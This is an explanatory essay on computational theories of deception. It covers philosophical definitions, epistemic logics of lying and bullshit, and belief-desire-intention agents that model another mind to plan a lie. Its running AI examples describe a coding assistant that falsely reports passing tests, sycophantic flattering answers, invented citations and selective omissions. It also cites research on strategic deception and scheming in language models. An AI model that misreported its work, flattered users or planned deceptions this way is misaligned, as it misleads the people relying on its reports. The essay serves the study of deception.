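# Computational theories of deception and their application to AI-enabled deception and societal trust

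## What counts as deception, and what must a computational theory of it explain?

Deception is the act of leading someone to believe what is false or, on wider definitions, of keeping them from believing what is true. Philosophers have written about it since Augustine, psychologists study how people deceive and how others catch them, and biologists use the word for camouflage and mimicry. Computer scientists began to study it seriously around the end of the 1990s, when programs had begun to trade and bargain over networks and needed a way to reason about partners that might not tell the truth. A computational theory of deception describes what the parties believe, what the deceiver does, and how beliefs change as a result, in terms precise enough for calculation. It may use logic, probability, game theory or simulation.

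Deception has become a more practical concern now that people rely on AI systems to write code and answer questions, and anyone can generate a convincing voice or photograph. Some of this output misleads people, but whether it counts as deception depends on the definition, and definitions differ. In the usual vocabulary, the *sender* is the party that produces a message or other signal, and the *receiver* is the party whose beliefs it may change.

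### Eight ways to deceive

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's *The Intent to Deceive* (1977) gives the widest of the standard definitions of deception. Under this definition, deception takes eight forms, because the sender can either cause or allow each of four outcomes: the receiver gains a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief or fails to gain a true belief. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the definition and supplies most of the examples in the table below.

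| The receiver… | The sender causes this | The sender allows this |
|---|---|---|
| gains a false belief | A householder packs a bag as if for a holiday, so that a thief will think the house empty | A manager lets a colleague believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for his health, knowing that the company forced him out |
| keeps a false belief | A seller produces a forged service record just as the buyer begins to doubt that a faulty car is sound | A parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
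| loses a true belief | Someone distracts a forgetful person so that a memory goes for good | Someone sees the distraction coming and does nothing |
| fails to gain a true belief | Someone hides the newspaper page that reports an earthquake abroad | Someone who knows about the earthquake does not mention it |

Chisholm and Feehan call the middle column deception by commission and the right-hand column deception by omission. The top two rows are "positive" deception, because the receiver ends up with a false belief, and the bottom two are "negative". *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) later formalized these forms in a logic of action and belief.

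Chisholm and Feehan's definition does not require intention, despite the title of their article. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On their definition, Steffi has deceived him. Many philosophers find that unacceptable and hold an *intentional definition*, on which deception requires the sender to intend the receiver to form a false belief.

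Mahon's own definition is of this kind but much narrower. The sender must intentionally cause the receiver to have or keep a false belief, must know or correctly believe that it is false, and must do so by bringing about evidence that the receiver relies on. Because of the evidence requirement, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England and Ben reads it and believes it, but not if he operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in vampires. Mahon also doubts that negative deception is deception, since not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga. His definition keeps only two of the eight forms in the table: causing someone to gain a false belief and causing someone to keep one.

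Both definitions have problems. Without a requirement of intention, nearly everyone would count as a deceiver nearly all the time under the bottom right-hand cell, since we all fail to pass on most of what we know. The narrow definition relies heavily on a fine distinction between ignorance and error, but much of what looks like mere withholding also sustains a related false belief. For example, a buyer who never sees a recall notice because the dealer hid it is ignorant of the recall, but he probably also goes on falsely believing that the car is safe.

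### Lies, misleading truths and their neighbours

Lying is more specific. On the traditional definition, as Mahon gives it, a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and the receiver need not believe it. "Deceive", by contrast, is a success verb like "persuade", so it applies only if someone ends up deceived.

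A lie can fail to deceive because the listener doesn't believe it, as when Sophie lies to Nicole that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her. A lie can also fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade has in fact moved to the cemetery, and the guards find him there.

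A speaker can also deceive with a *misleading truth*, a true statement chosen so that the receiver draws a false conclusion. This can succeed where a lie might not. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him.

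Definitions of deception differ on whether it has to succeed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, borrows a definition from psychology that counts a deliberate attempt as deception whether or not it works. If a definition requires success, researchers have to measure what the user ended up believing. Otherwise, they can look at the sender alone, but they need evidence of an attempt.

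In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) uses the example of an estate agent showing a customer round a flat to distinguish lying from four related cases. The agent lies when he claims ten years in the business, having just started. He misleads with a truth when he remarks how brightly the parquet shines, hoping the customer will infer that it is good quality. He makes an honest error if he says the flat was recently renovated and wrongly believes it. He withholds information if he doesn't mention the noisy neighbours who drove out the last tenant. If he says previous tenants were satisfied, though he never met them, his claim is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called *bullshit*, a statement made without regard to whether it is true.

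Logicians usually define bullshit as a statement that the sender neither believes to be true nor believes to be false. That definition fits the tenants, but it doesn't quite match Frankfurt's idea, because someone can have a definite opinion about whether a statement is true and still ignore it while talking.

*Hallucination* is false or unsupported content that an AI model produces by error. It resembles honest error in that nothing shows an aim to mislead, and it resembles bullshit in that the process producing the sentence may not have checked it against anything. Researchers disagree about whether it is deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count it as deception because they define deception as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whatever causes those outputs. They then classify deception by how goal-directed it is.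 "Behavioral" deception is a side effect of training, while "strategic" deception requires evidence that the system selected a misleading output because it would advance an objective. *AI Deception* (2025) separates hallucination from deception because the remedies differ. Hallucination calls for better data and calibration, and deception for adversarial testing and causal analysis. The paper concedes that some bullshit would meet its causal criteria for deception, and it tries to distinguish the two by whether the misleading pattern is reproducible and optimised.

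Manipulation overlaps with deception but is distinct from it. A man who uses his sister's guilt to get her to lend him money may say nothing untrue and leave her with no false belief. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulations cause false beliefs and still are not deceptions, so the traditional definitions need extra clauses to exclude them.

### Five test cases

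Five cases involving AI cover most of the ground on which the definitions diverge.

In the *false test report*, a coding assistant edits a program, runs the tests and tells the user that they passed, although its log shows a failure. The statement is false and the user believes it. Whether it is a lie depends on whether the assistant had the failure "in mind", a phrase that would need to be defined. *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment on how AI agents trade off honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task, uses a workable substitute. It counts a claim as false only if something the agent had already read contradicts it. A second check searches the reasoning that the agent wrote before sending the message for an admission that the claim was false or that the agent could not verify it. Under this rule, an assistant that never opened the log would not be counted as lying, which seems right,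 though it might well be bullshitting. The rule does not distinguish an assistant that misread the log from one that read it correctly, unless the written reasoning shows the difference.

The *selective advert* contains no false statements. A sales assistant describes a phone's excellent camera and long battery life but doesn't mention that the screen tends to fail within a year. Tests for false claims will miss this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests an agent that handles customers' claims, and its grading instructions don't count omission, steering or any true statement as a false claim. That is a reasonable way to count falsehoods cleanly, but the selective advert would get a perfect score. The gap is common among benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. Shi and colleagues examined 50 and found that all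 of them test for fabrication, while 18% test for omission. Only three touch on misleading truths, and none focuses on them.

In the *invented citation* case, a student asks a model for sources, and the model supplies a nonexistent journal article, complete with authors and page numbers. The student now believes that the article exists. This is the purest instance of hallucination among the five cases. It is not deception on Mahon's definition unless someone can show that the model aimed at the false belief, but it clearly is on Chisholm and Feehan's. Shi and colleagues collected fabrication rates from studies of 2023 and 2024 that range from 6% to over 90%, so the rate must depend heavily on the model and the request.

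In the *flattering answer*, a user shows a chatbot a loan calculation with a mistake in it, and the chatbot says that the calculation looks right. The user keeps a false belief that a franker answer would have corrected. Developers commonly train chatbots by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to like agreement. This can produce a habit of agreeing, which researchers call sycophancy. The resulting error may be unintended, but it isn't random, because training rewarded the habit. Shi and colleagues show that a model's words alone reveal little about why it produced them. A model might make the same claim, that a supplement has strong clinical support, because it lacks the facts, because training rewarded agreement with a hopeful user, or because the false belief serves an objective such as keeping the user engaged.

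The last case is the *cloned voice*. A fraudster phones a woman using an AI copy of her son's voice and says that he has had an accident and needs money. The human fraudster is a deceiver on any definition. The copied voice is an example of *synthetic media*, which is text, audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered. The words "it's me" are a lie, but the sound of the voice also gives false evidence that a statement alone could not. Using it is closer to wearing a police uniform than to saying "I am a policeman". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) assigns the deceptive aim to the human in such cases, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for the effect it will have. This leaves unclear how to describe the software's part.

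### What a computational theory has to supply

In *Artificial liars* (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted that artificial agents would deliberately deceive people and each other. *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, his extended abstract of the same argument, starts from ordinary jobs rather than rogue machines. A database that guards secrets sometimes has to give an unauthorised user a cover story, because a refusal would reveal that there is something to hide. A bidding agent would serve its owner poorly if it disclosed what they were willing to pay. A personal assistant might shade the truth to steer its owner away from a short-sighted choice, as doctors sometimes play down side effects so as not to discourage a patient.

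Castelfranchi's prediction that machines would mislead people holds up fairly well, but the way he expected it to happen fits some of the five cases badly. In his examples, the deception serves a purpose that somebody built into the agent. No developer wants a false test report, and the flattering answer grew out of a reward for something else. Two years after making the prediction, Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, called for a theory of trust and deception for settings where people and artificial agents interact. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a full computational theory was still missing. Such a theory needs at least four parts.

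A computational theory of deception must represent what both parties believe. To believe a claim is to take it as true and to be disposed to reason and act accordingly. The sender has beliefs about the world and about the receiver's beliefs. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, which deals with dialogue systems, adds a further layer. A hearer sees through a deception on coming to believe that the speaker does not believe what he says, so a speaker who counts on success must have a view about what the hearer thinks he believes. In the cloned-voice call, the fraudster believes that the son is safe, that the mother does not know this, and that she takes the caller to be sincere. The ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends is called *theory of mind*.

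A second requirement is a test for intention or a substitute for one. Intending an effect means acting in order to bring it about, which is more than foreseeing it. A doctor who gives a frightening diagnosis foresees distress but does not aim to cause it. Shkolnikov uses two coins to show why outward behaviour alone can't establish intention. One coin determines whether a system announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces "I will trade, I will not admit it". This looks exactly like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the mechanism chose the concealment for its effect on anyone. Heather Roff, a researcher on AI and security, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* that intent presupposes a theory of mind, and that one can then either trace the intent to a human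 user or accept that agents can deceive without it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take the second option and judge deception from the perspective of the person deceived. *functional analysis of human deception* gives a *functional definition*, under which behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead others, whether or not anyone intends it.

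Belief also comes in degrees, which a theory can represent as probabilities. A probability is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so a user who gives 0.7 to "the tests passed" gives 0.3 to "the tests failed". Misleading someone can then consist of moving a probability the wrong way, say from 0.7 to 0.9 when the tests failed, without turning disbelief into belief. *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2003) describes agents that deceive within this kind of probabilistic model of mental states.

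The third requirement is a rule by which messages change beliefs, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. Write P(H) for the probability of a claim H before any message arrives, and P(H | E) for its probability given the message E. The rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E | H) is how probable the message would be if the claim were true and P(E) is how probable the message is overall. The result, P(H | E), is the *posterior*. Counting makes it easier to see. Take 1,000 runs of the coding assistant, of which 700 really pass. Suppose the user thinks that the assistant reports "passed" after 95% of real passes and after 20% of failures. That makes 665 correct reports of a pass and 60 false ones, 725 in all. On hearing "passed", the user's probability that the tests did pass should go from 0.70 to 665/725, or about 0.92. If the log shows a failure, the message has carried the user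 some way towards a falsehood, even though the user reasoned correctly. An assistant that said "passed" every time would leave a user who knew its habit at 0.70, because its report would carry no information. Deception by message therefore depends on the receiver having some reason to believe the sender.

Finally, a theory has to extend from one sender and one receiver to a *hybrid society*, a population in which people and artificial agents communicate and act on each other's messages. The example above can be extended to show how one sender's conduct can harm another. Suppose stories of false test reports spread, and users come to think that assistants in general report "passed" after 60% of failures rather than 20%. Users now expect 180 false reports alongside the 665 true ones, and the posterior after "passed" falls from 0.92 to about 0.79. It falls for every assistant that users cannot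 tell apart from the unreliable ones, including any that has never made a false report. *Societal trust*, people's general readiness to rely on others, on institutions and on the information they receive, is much broader than confidence in test reports, and a theory limited to two parties can't predict whether losses of this kind stay local or spread.

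## How does logic describe a lie and the belief it produces?

Logicians treat "believes that" as an operator, a symbol that attaches to a sentence to make a longer one. Let p be the sentence "the tests passed". Then Bₛp means that the sender believes the tests passed, and Bᵣp means that the receiver does. The symbol ¬ means "not", so Bₛ¬p means that the sender believes the tests did not pass, whereas ¬Bₛp means only that the sender lacks the belief that they passed. The second is also true of someone who has never seen the results. Operators can stack, so BᵣBₛp means that the receiver believes that the sender believes p.

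A model made of *possible worlds*, each a complete way that things might be, determines which of these sentences are true. For every world, the model lists the worlds that each party considers possible there, and a party believes whatever is true in all the worlds on its list. Two worlds are enough to model the false test report.

| World | The assistant considers possible | The user considers possible, before the report | The user considers possible, after the report |
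|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed (the actual world) | failed | failed, passed | passed |
| Tests passed | passed | failed, passed | passed |

The top row shows the actual situation. The assistant has read the log correctly and considers only failure possible, so it believes that the tests failed. Before the report, the user considers both worlds possible and so believes neither p nor ¬p. After the report, the user considers only "passed" possible and so falsely believes that the tests passed.

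### How a message changes the model

The last column follows a rule from *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a paper in dynamic epistemic logic. In this logic, a message is an operation that turns one model into another. Van Ditmarsch starts from the traditional definition of lying but sets aside the intention and uses only the sender's belief. An announcement of p is truthful if Bₛp holds, a lie if Bₛ¬p holds, and a bluff if neither holds. A truthful announcement can still be false, because the sender may be mistaken.

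The update is the same for all three. The receiver drops every world in which the sender does not believe p, and the sender's list does not change. In the example, the assistant believes "passed" only in the world where the tests did pass, so the user drops the other world. The user also comes to believe that the assistant believes p, because this is true in the only world left on the user's list. After a lie, the receiver therefore believes exactly what he would have believed after a truthful announcement, and van Ditmarsch makes this an axiom.

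Two simpler approaches fail. The standard logic of truthful announcements deletes every world in which the announcement is false. For a lie, that includes the actual world, which the model must keep to represent the user's error of no longer considering it possible. The second approach treats the assistant's lie as an outsider's false announcement that the assistant believes p. Everyone would then accept the announcement, including the assistant, which already believes the opposite and would end up with contradictory beliefs.

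### Credulous, sceptical and belief-revising receivers

So far the user had no opinion about the tests. Suppose instead that the user has seen the failure message and correctly believes that the tests failed. The user's list then contains only the world where they failed, and the report "passed" removes it, leaving the list empty. A party believes whatever holds in every world on its list. An empty list contains no world where a sentence could be false, so the user now believes every sentence, including that the tests passed, that they failed, and claims unrelated to the tests.

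A *credulous* receiver accepts every message, even if it makes the receiver's beliefs inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch illustrates credulity with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero tells his friends in a café that he has only one arm while gesturing with both hands, and they commiserate with him.

A *sceptical* receiver first checks whether the message contradicts what he already believes. If it doesn't, he accepts it just as a credulous receiver would. If it does, he keeps his opinion without settling whether the sender lied, bluffed or made a mistake. The user who has seen the failure message therefore still believes that the tests failed. This rule is sensible when the message is a lie, but it also makes the receiver reject an honest correction of a false belief.

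A *belief-revising* receiver ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones. A message reorders the worlds without removing any. Those in which the sender was truthful move to the top, followed by those in which the sender bluffed, and then those in which the sender lied. The user who thought that the tests had failed now believes that they passed, but still considers the world where they failed possible. If the user then opens the log and rules out the world where they passed, only the world where they failed remains. In this small model the assistant was lying in that world, so the user discovers the failure and the lie at the same time.

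The belief-revising receiver looks more like a person than the other two do, since people change their minds and change them back. Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, keeps receivers consistent in another way, by adding a step to the update in which they react to misinformation.

### Lies about what someone believes

People also lie about beliefs, their own or other people's, and these lies can have strange effects. Van Ditmarsch uses an old riddle to work through an example. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, 0 or higher, in private, and both know that their numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3.

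Anne says truthfully, "I do not know your number." She therefore cannot have 0, or she would have known that Bill had 1. Bill now lies and says, "I know your number." As far as Anne can tell, he has either 1 or 3. If he had 1, he would have known that she had 0 or 2, and her statement would have ruled out 0. So she believes him, wrongly concludes that he has 1, and says, "I know your number."

Bill can use Anne's honest mistake to work out her number. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5. He couldn't have known her number with either, so she would not have believed him. She did believe him, so she must have 2. Bill now knows her number, so what he said has become true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2013) studies lies that become true when someone tells them.

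A lie that fails can be informative too. Suppose Anne opens with the lie, "I know your number." Bill has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4 and that she couldn't work out his number from either. If he is a sceptical receiver, he rejects the claim. But if Anne had 4, she would have known that the lie would fail. If she had 2, she might have hoped that he had 1 and would believe her. Her attempt therefore gives him some reason to think that she has 2.

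Lies about beliefs also make success harder to define. Suppose it is dry in Seville and someone tells you, "It is raining in Seville and you don't know it." If the lie works, you believe that it is raining, but then you can't consistently believe the whole statement, which includes the claim that you don't know about the rain.

### Formulas for bullshit and misleading truths

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, restore the sender's intention. They add two operators to belief: Iₛ means that the sender intends something to be so, and C means that the sender communicates a sentence to the receiver. They define four kinds of dishonesty, using ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then".

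| Act | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cp ∧ Bₛ¬p ∧ IₛBᵣp | The sender says p, believes it false and intends the receiver to believe it |
| Bullshit | Cp ∧ ¬Bₛp ∧ ¬Bₛ¬p | The sender says p and has no belief either way |
| Withholding | ¬Cp ∧ Bₛp ∧ Iₛ¬Bᵣp | The sender believes p, does not say it and intends the receiver not to believe it |
| Half-truth | Cp ∧ Bₛp ∧ IₛBᵣp ∧ Bₛ¬q ∧ ¬C¬q ∧ ¬BₛBᵣq ∧ BₛBᵣ(p → q) ∧ IₛBᵣq | The sender says p sincerely, so that the receiver will infer q, which the sender believes false |

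Their "half-truth" is what the first section called a misleading truth. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He expects her to infer that his income is stable, but he knows that his employer is almost bankrupt. *A Logical Account of Lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010) had earlier used "deception" for much the same thing.

Sakama and colleagues prove from these formulas that a sender who says p and intends the receiver to believe it is exactly one of three things: sincere, lying or bullshitting. In the case of the false test report, the assistant is lying if it read the log correctly, sincere if it misread the log, and bullshitting if it never opened it. The Trilemma experiment checked claims against what the agent had already read, in effect using that as a stand-in for Bₛ¬p.

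Adding "I believe" to a statement can change how these logics classify it. Suppose the assistant never opened the log and says, "I believe that the tests passed." These logics assume that agents know their own beliefs, so the assistant believes that it does not believe the tests passed, and the statement is a lie. Sakama and colleagues prove that, as a result, nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call the assistant's statement a bluff, with or without "I believe". He shows how to rewrite any statement to remove an opening "I believe", and he classifies what is left. That seems closer to ordinary speech, where "I believe" usually weakens a claim.

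Under these formulas, a report that contains one lie and nine sincere claims is a lie as a whole. Bullshit statements, however, can combine into a lie. Suppose an assistant has no idea which of two files contains a program's only bug, but says first that it is in one and later that it is in the other. Each statement is bullshit, but the combination isn't, because the assistant believes that the two can't both be true. If it intends the user to believe both, it is lying.

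In the selective advert, let p be the praise for the phone's camera and battery, and q the unspoken claim that the phone is reliable. The advert is a half-truth if the assistant believes q is false, expects the customer to infer q from p, and intends that to happen. A liar needs an intention about the receiver's beliefs, but the clause BₛBᵣ(p → q) requires someone who tells a half-truth to also have a belief about how the receiver reasons. A system that praises cameras and batteries only because advertisements generally do would mislead the customer just as badly without meeting the definition.

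In every half-truth, the sender also withholds the fact that q is false. Van Ditmarsch argues that an agent can lie by doing nothing if everyone knows that the agent must act in certain circumstances, and so disagrees with philosophers who hold that an omission is never a lie. For example, a coding assistant that has agreed to send an alert whenever a test fails can falsely report a pass by staying silent.

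Sakama and colleagues rank these acts in a set of maxims for dishonest agents. An agent should prefer bullshit to a lie, withholding information to either, and a half-truth to all three, whenever the preferred act is enough. The selective advert is a half-truth, so it ranks as the mildest of the four. But the ranking depends on how far senders depart from what they believe, and leaves out the harm to a customer whose screen fails.

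The intention clause in the definition of a lie is sometimes too strict. Sakama and colleagues take an example from Mahon, in which a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, because the agent is an informant. He intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a second kind of lie, with IₛBᵣBₛp in place of IₛBᵣp. They also consider a woman who gets rid of a telephone salesman by saying that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes this, as long as he believes that she can't talk. For such cases they define a lie with an objective, in which the sender aims to produce some further belief. A coding assistant that says "passed" so that the user will accept the work might fit this definition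 better than the simple one.

### The message has to cause the belief

All four formulas describe only the sender, so a lie is still a lie if the user doesn't believe it. Adding Bᵣp, the condition that the receiver believes p, is not enough to turn a lie into deception. Sakama and colleagues reject an earlier definition along these lines because it makes someone a deceiver regardless of what they did. For example, the user might believe that the tests passed because of a green tick on a dashboard and never read the assistant's message.

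They suggest a causal connective instead, written ⇒. Deception by lying is then LIE(p) ⇒ Bᵣp, which means that the lie took place and the receiver's belief in p is a consequence of it. If the receiver already believed p, the lie must have helped sustain that belief. They define deception by bullshit, withholding and half-truth in the same way.

Epistemic causal logic develops this into a full system. Beliefs are time-stamped, so an utterance at one moment can cause a belief at the next. Deception can occur through a lie, a bluff, a true statement or an omission, and intention is an optional condition. The system also covers indirect deception, in which a false claim passes from person to person. For example, someone who sincerely repeats an assistant's lie can deceive a colleague.

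Causal claims are more open to revision than most logical conclusions. Sakama and Caminada describe reasoning about deception as nonmonotonic, which means that new information can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. We may conclude that the assistant's report deceived the user, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn about the dashboard. To show that the report deceived the user, we need some idea of what the user would have believed without it.

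The simple causal formula requires the sender to believe that p is false, but it doesn't require p to be false. It therefore counts Pablo, in Sartre's story, as deceiving the guards, even though they ended up with a true belief. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* makes the distinction needed to fix this, between whether an utterance is true and whether the speaker believes it.

### Objections, and what the logics are good for

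The agents in these logics are ideal reasoners who believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Sakama and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, and it distorts both test cases. Suppose an assistant has read every line of a program and correctly believes that the program contains those lines. If the lines guarantee that a test will fail, then in this logic the assistant believes the test will fail, even though it may never have worked this out. If it says "the test will pass" and intends the user to believe this, it counts as a liar. A sender also communicates everything that a statement entails. A seller who hides the screen defect in forty pages of technical data, from which an engineer could deduce it, therefore counts as having told the customer about the defect, though most customers would disagree.

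The logics also have no degrees of belief. A receiver either accepts a lie completely or rejects it, whereas the user in the first section only became more confident on hearing "passed". A plausibility ranking orders worlds but doesn't measure how far apart they are. I think the treatment of trust is a bigger problem. Whether the receiver is credulous or sceptical, a lie can fail only if the receiver already believes the contrary. The sender's record makes no difference, so if an assistant has misled a user ten times about other test runs, the user will still accept the eleventh report. Van Ditmarsch lists both limits and suggests future work on models that keep a history of past lies. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010) covers the opposite extreme with liar's dice, a bluffing game in which lies produce no false beliefs. Most dealings with AI systems fall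 between that game and complete credulity.

Intention is the weakest part of these accounts. Sarkadi calls it the most persistent component of philosophical definitions of deception, yet van Ditmarsch leaves it out, and Sakama and colleagues treat it as a basic operator. Their axioms relate intentions to each other and to beliefs, but provide no way to tell whether a system has any intentions. Some of the axioms are also questionable. Under one, agents intend to communicate everything they communicate, which rules out slips of the tongue. Under another, agents who intend something also intend everything that logically follows from it, so foreseen consequences can count as intended. Applying the intention operator Iₛ to an actual machine requires a test of the kind that *Honesty Is the Best Policy* proposes, which defines deception in causal models of learning agents.

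Van Ditmarsch notes a related gap in his logic, which does not distinguish between an agent who truthfully announces something and an outsider who announces that the agent believes it. The cloned-voice fraud depends on that difference, because the mother believes her son is phoning when the caller is a fraudster.

The best reply to these objections is that formulas make people say exactly what they mean and let anyone check what follows. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, put twelve philosophical definitions into one logic and compared them. Changing a single operator can change whether a statement counts as a lie. In a simple definition from Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS*, a liar says p and *knows* that p is false. Pablo's statement was true, so he could not have known it was false, and by this definition he did not lie. If the definition says "believes" instead, he did lie,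 because he thought his statement was false.

Some of the checking can also be automated. Van Ditmarsch proves that his logics are complete, meaning that every formula true in all the relevant models can be proved from the axioms. For his basic logics of lying, he does this by showing how to rewrite any formula about announcements as one about beliefs alone. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* translates its theories into answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the situations that satisfy them. Such a program could work out whether a given set of beliefs, intentions and messages amounts to a lie, a half-truth or a mistake, but someone still has to supply the beliefs and intentions. For the false test report, the log at least shows what the assistant had access to, while for the selective advert they would also need evidence of what the assistant expected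 the customer to infer.

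## How can a program plan a deception by modelling another mind?

In the logics of lying, someone has to supply the agents' beliefs and intentions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores both as data. Its beliefs are sentences it treats as true, and its desires are situations it would bring about if it could. Its intentions are the desires it has committed to and the plans it is following to achieve them. When something happens, such as another agent asking a question, the program updates its beliefs, picks a plan that serves one of its desires and takes the next step.

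In *Deception* (2018), Sarkadi chose BDI agents because behaviour alone can hide a motive. Suppose you hate tea but drink it every day in front of a friend so that they will think you like it. The friend sees only that you drink tea, and the most likely explanation is that you like it. If you were a BDI agent, the friend could look through your list of desires and find "my friend believes that I like tea". This makes the intentional definition of deception easy to apply, but only because a programmer wrote the intention down.

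### What the sender knows about the receiver

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a BDI agent called Donald, who tries to deceive another agent called Ivan. In their main example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is a possible buyer. Donald believes that a certain BMW is unsafe and not worth buying, but he wants Ivan to believe he should buy it. Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe. Donald knows that Ivan believes a safe car is worth buying.

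Donald models Ivan in a way that combines two psychological accounts of theory of mind. According to *theory-theory*, people keep a stock of beliefs about what others believe. According to *simulation theory*, they put themselves in another person's place and work out what that person would think. Donald keeps a stock of beliefs about Ivan, and he simulates Ivan by adding a possible answer to that stock and working out what follows.

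Sarkadi and colleagues wrote the agents in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Donald can record that Ivan believes a claim, believes its denial, believes neither, or would infer one claim from another. Jason also labels each belief with its source, and the researchers added a rule that when one agent tells another something, the listener concludes that the speaker believes it. This rule assumes that every speaker is sincere, even though the study is about deception.

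Sarkadi and colleagues hold that Donald cannot deceive Ivan without a model of Ivan. They would not call it deception if Ivan drew a false conclusion from a remark Donald made at random. On this view, a chatbot that gives a flattering answer because training has made it tend to agree has not deceived the user, even if the user then takes out the wrong loan.

### One exchange, step by step

Three numbers between 0 and 1 affect what Donald does. In the paper's worked example, Ivan's trust in Donald is 0.4, Donald's skill at reading that trust is 0.8, and his confidence in his model of Ivan is also 0.8. The paper uses symbols, but the steps are easier to follow with the car.

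1. Ivan asks whether the car is safe.
2. Donald imagines answering "not safe". If Ivan believed this, nothing in Donald's model would lead him to buy the car, so the answer would not achieve what Donald wants.
3. Donald imagines answering "safe". Ivan would believe it, combine it with his belief that safe cars are worth buying, and conclude that he should buy the car. This is what Donald wants.
4. Donald estimates his chance of success by multiplying the three numbers: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.
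5. Donald is "cautious", which means that he attempts deception only if the estimate is at least 0.75. He therefore tells the truth and says that the car is not safe.
6. Ivan is "sceptical", which means that he believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75. It is 0.4, so he decides that the opposite of the answer is true, believes that the car is safe and concludes that he should buy it.

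Ivan is misled because Donald gave up trying to mislead him. The outcome would be different if either agent had the model's other personality. A "reckless" sender attempts deception if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "credulous" receiver believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25.

| | Sceptical Ivan | Credulous Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious Donald** says "not safe" | Believes the car is safe: misled by the truth | Believes the car is unsafe: not misled |
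| **Reckless Donald** says "safe" | Believes the car is unsafe: not misled | Believes the car is safe: misled by a lie |

Sarkadi and colleagues call the top left-hand outcome unintended deception. They consider it their most important result because it suggests that scepticism can make people easier to mislead. But their definition of deception requires an intention, and Donald had dropped his. The outcome fits Chisholm and Feehan's definition better.

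The result also depends on an unusual kind of scepticism, in which Ivan believes the opposite of whatever an untrusted sender tells him. Van Ditmarsch's sceptical receiver instead keeps his existing opinion when a message contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, Ivan's response to "not safe" makes sense only if Donald is more likely to say it about a safe car than about an unsafe one. If Donald's answer carries no information, Ivan should stay as uncertain as he was. A buyer who thought about what car dealers want would probably believe a dealer who called his own car unsafe. Ivan can't reason this way, because his model of Donald contains only the belief that Donald knows the answer.

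Donald's estimate is questionable too. The trust level and Ivan's personality fully determine Ivan's response, so a lie would always fail with the sceptic and always work with the credulous buyer, and an estimate of 0.26 is wrong in both cases. Multiplying by skill also means that poor skill always lowers the estimate, although someone who reads trust badly should sometimes overestimate trust. With skill and confidence both at 0.8, the estimate can't exceed 0.64 even if Ivan trusts Donald completely, so this cautious Donald would never lie. The paper gives no method for measuring the three numbers.

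### Agents that lie, bullshit or deceive

A year earlier, many of the same researchers had presented a simpler dishonest agent in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson and colleagues, 2018). Also a BDI agent in Jason, it could choose to lie, bullshit or deceive to change another agent's beliefs. According to Sarkadi and colleagues, it worked with complete certainty. It did not simulate the other agent to find the best thing to say, and it did not account for trust, skill or the chance that its model was wrong.

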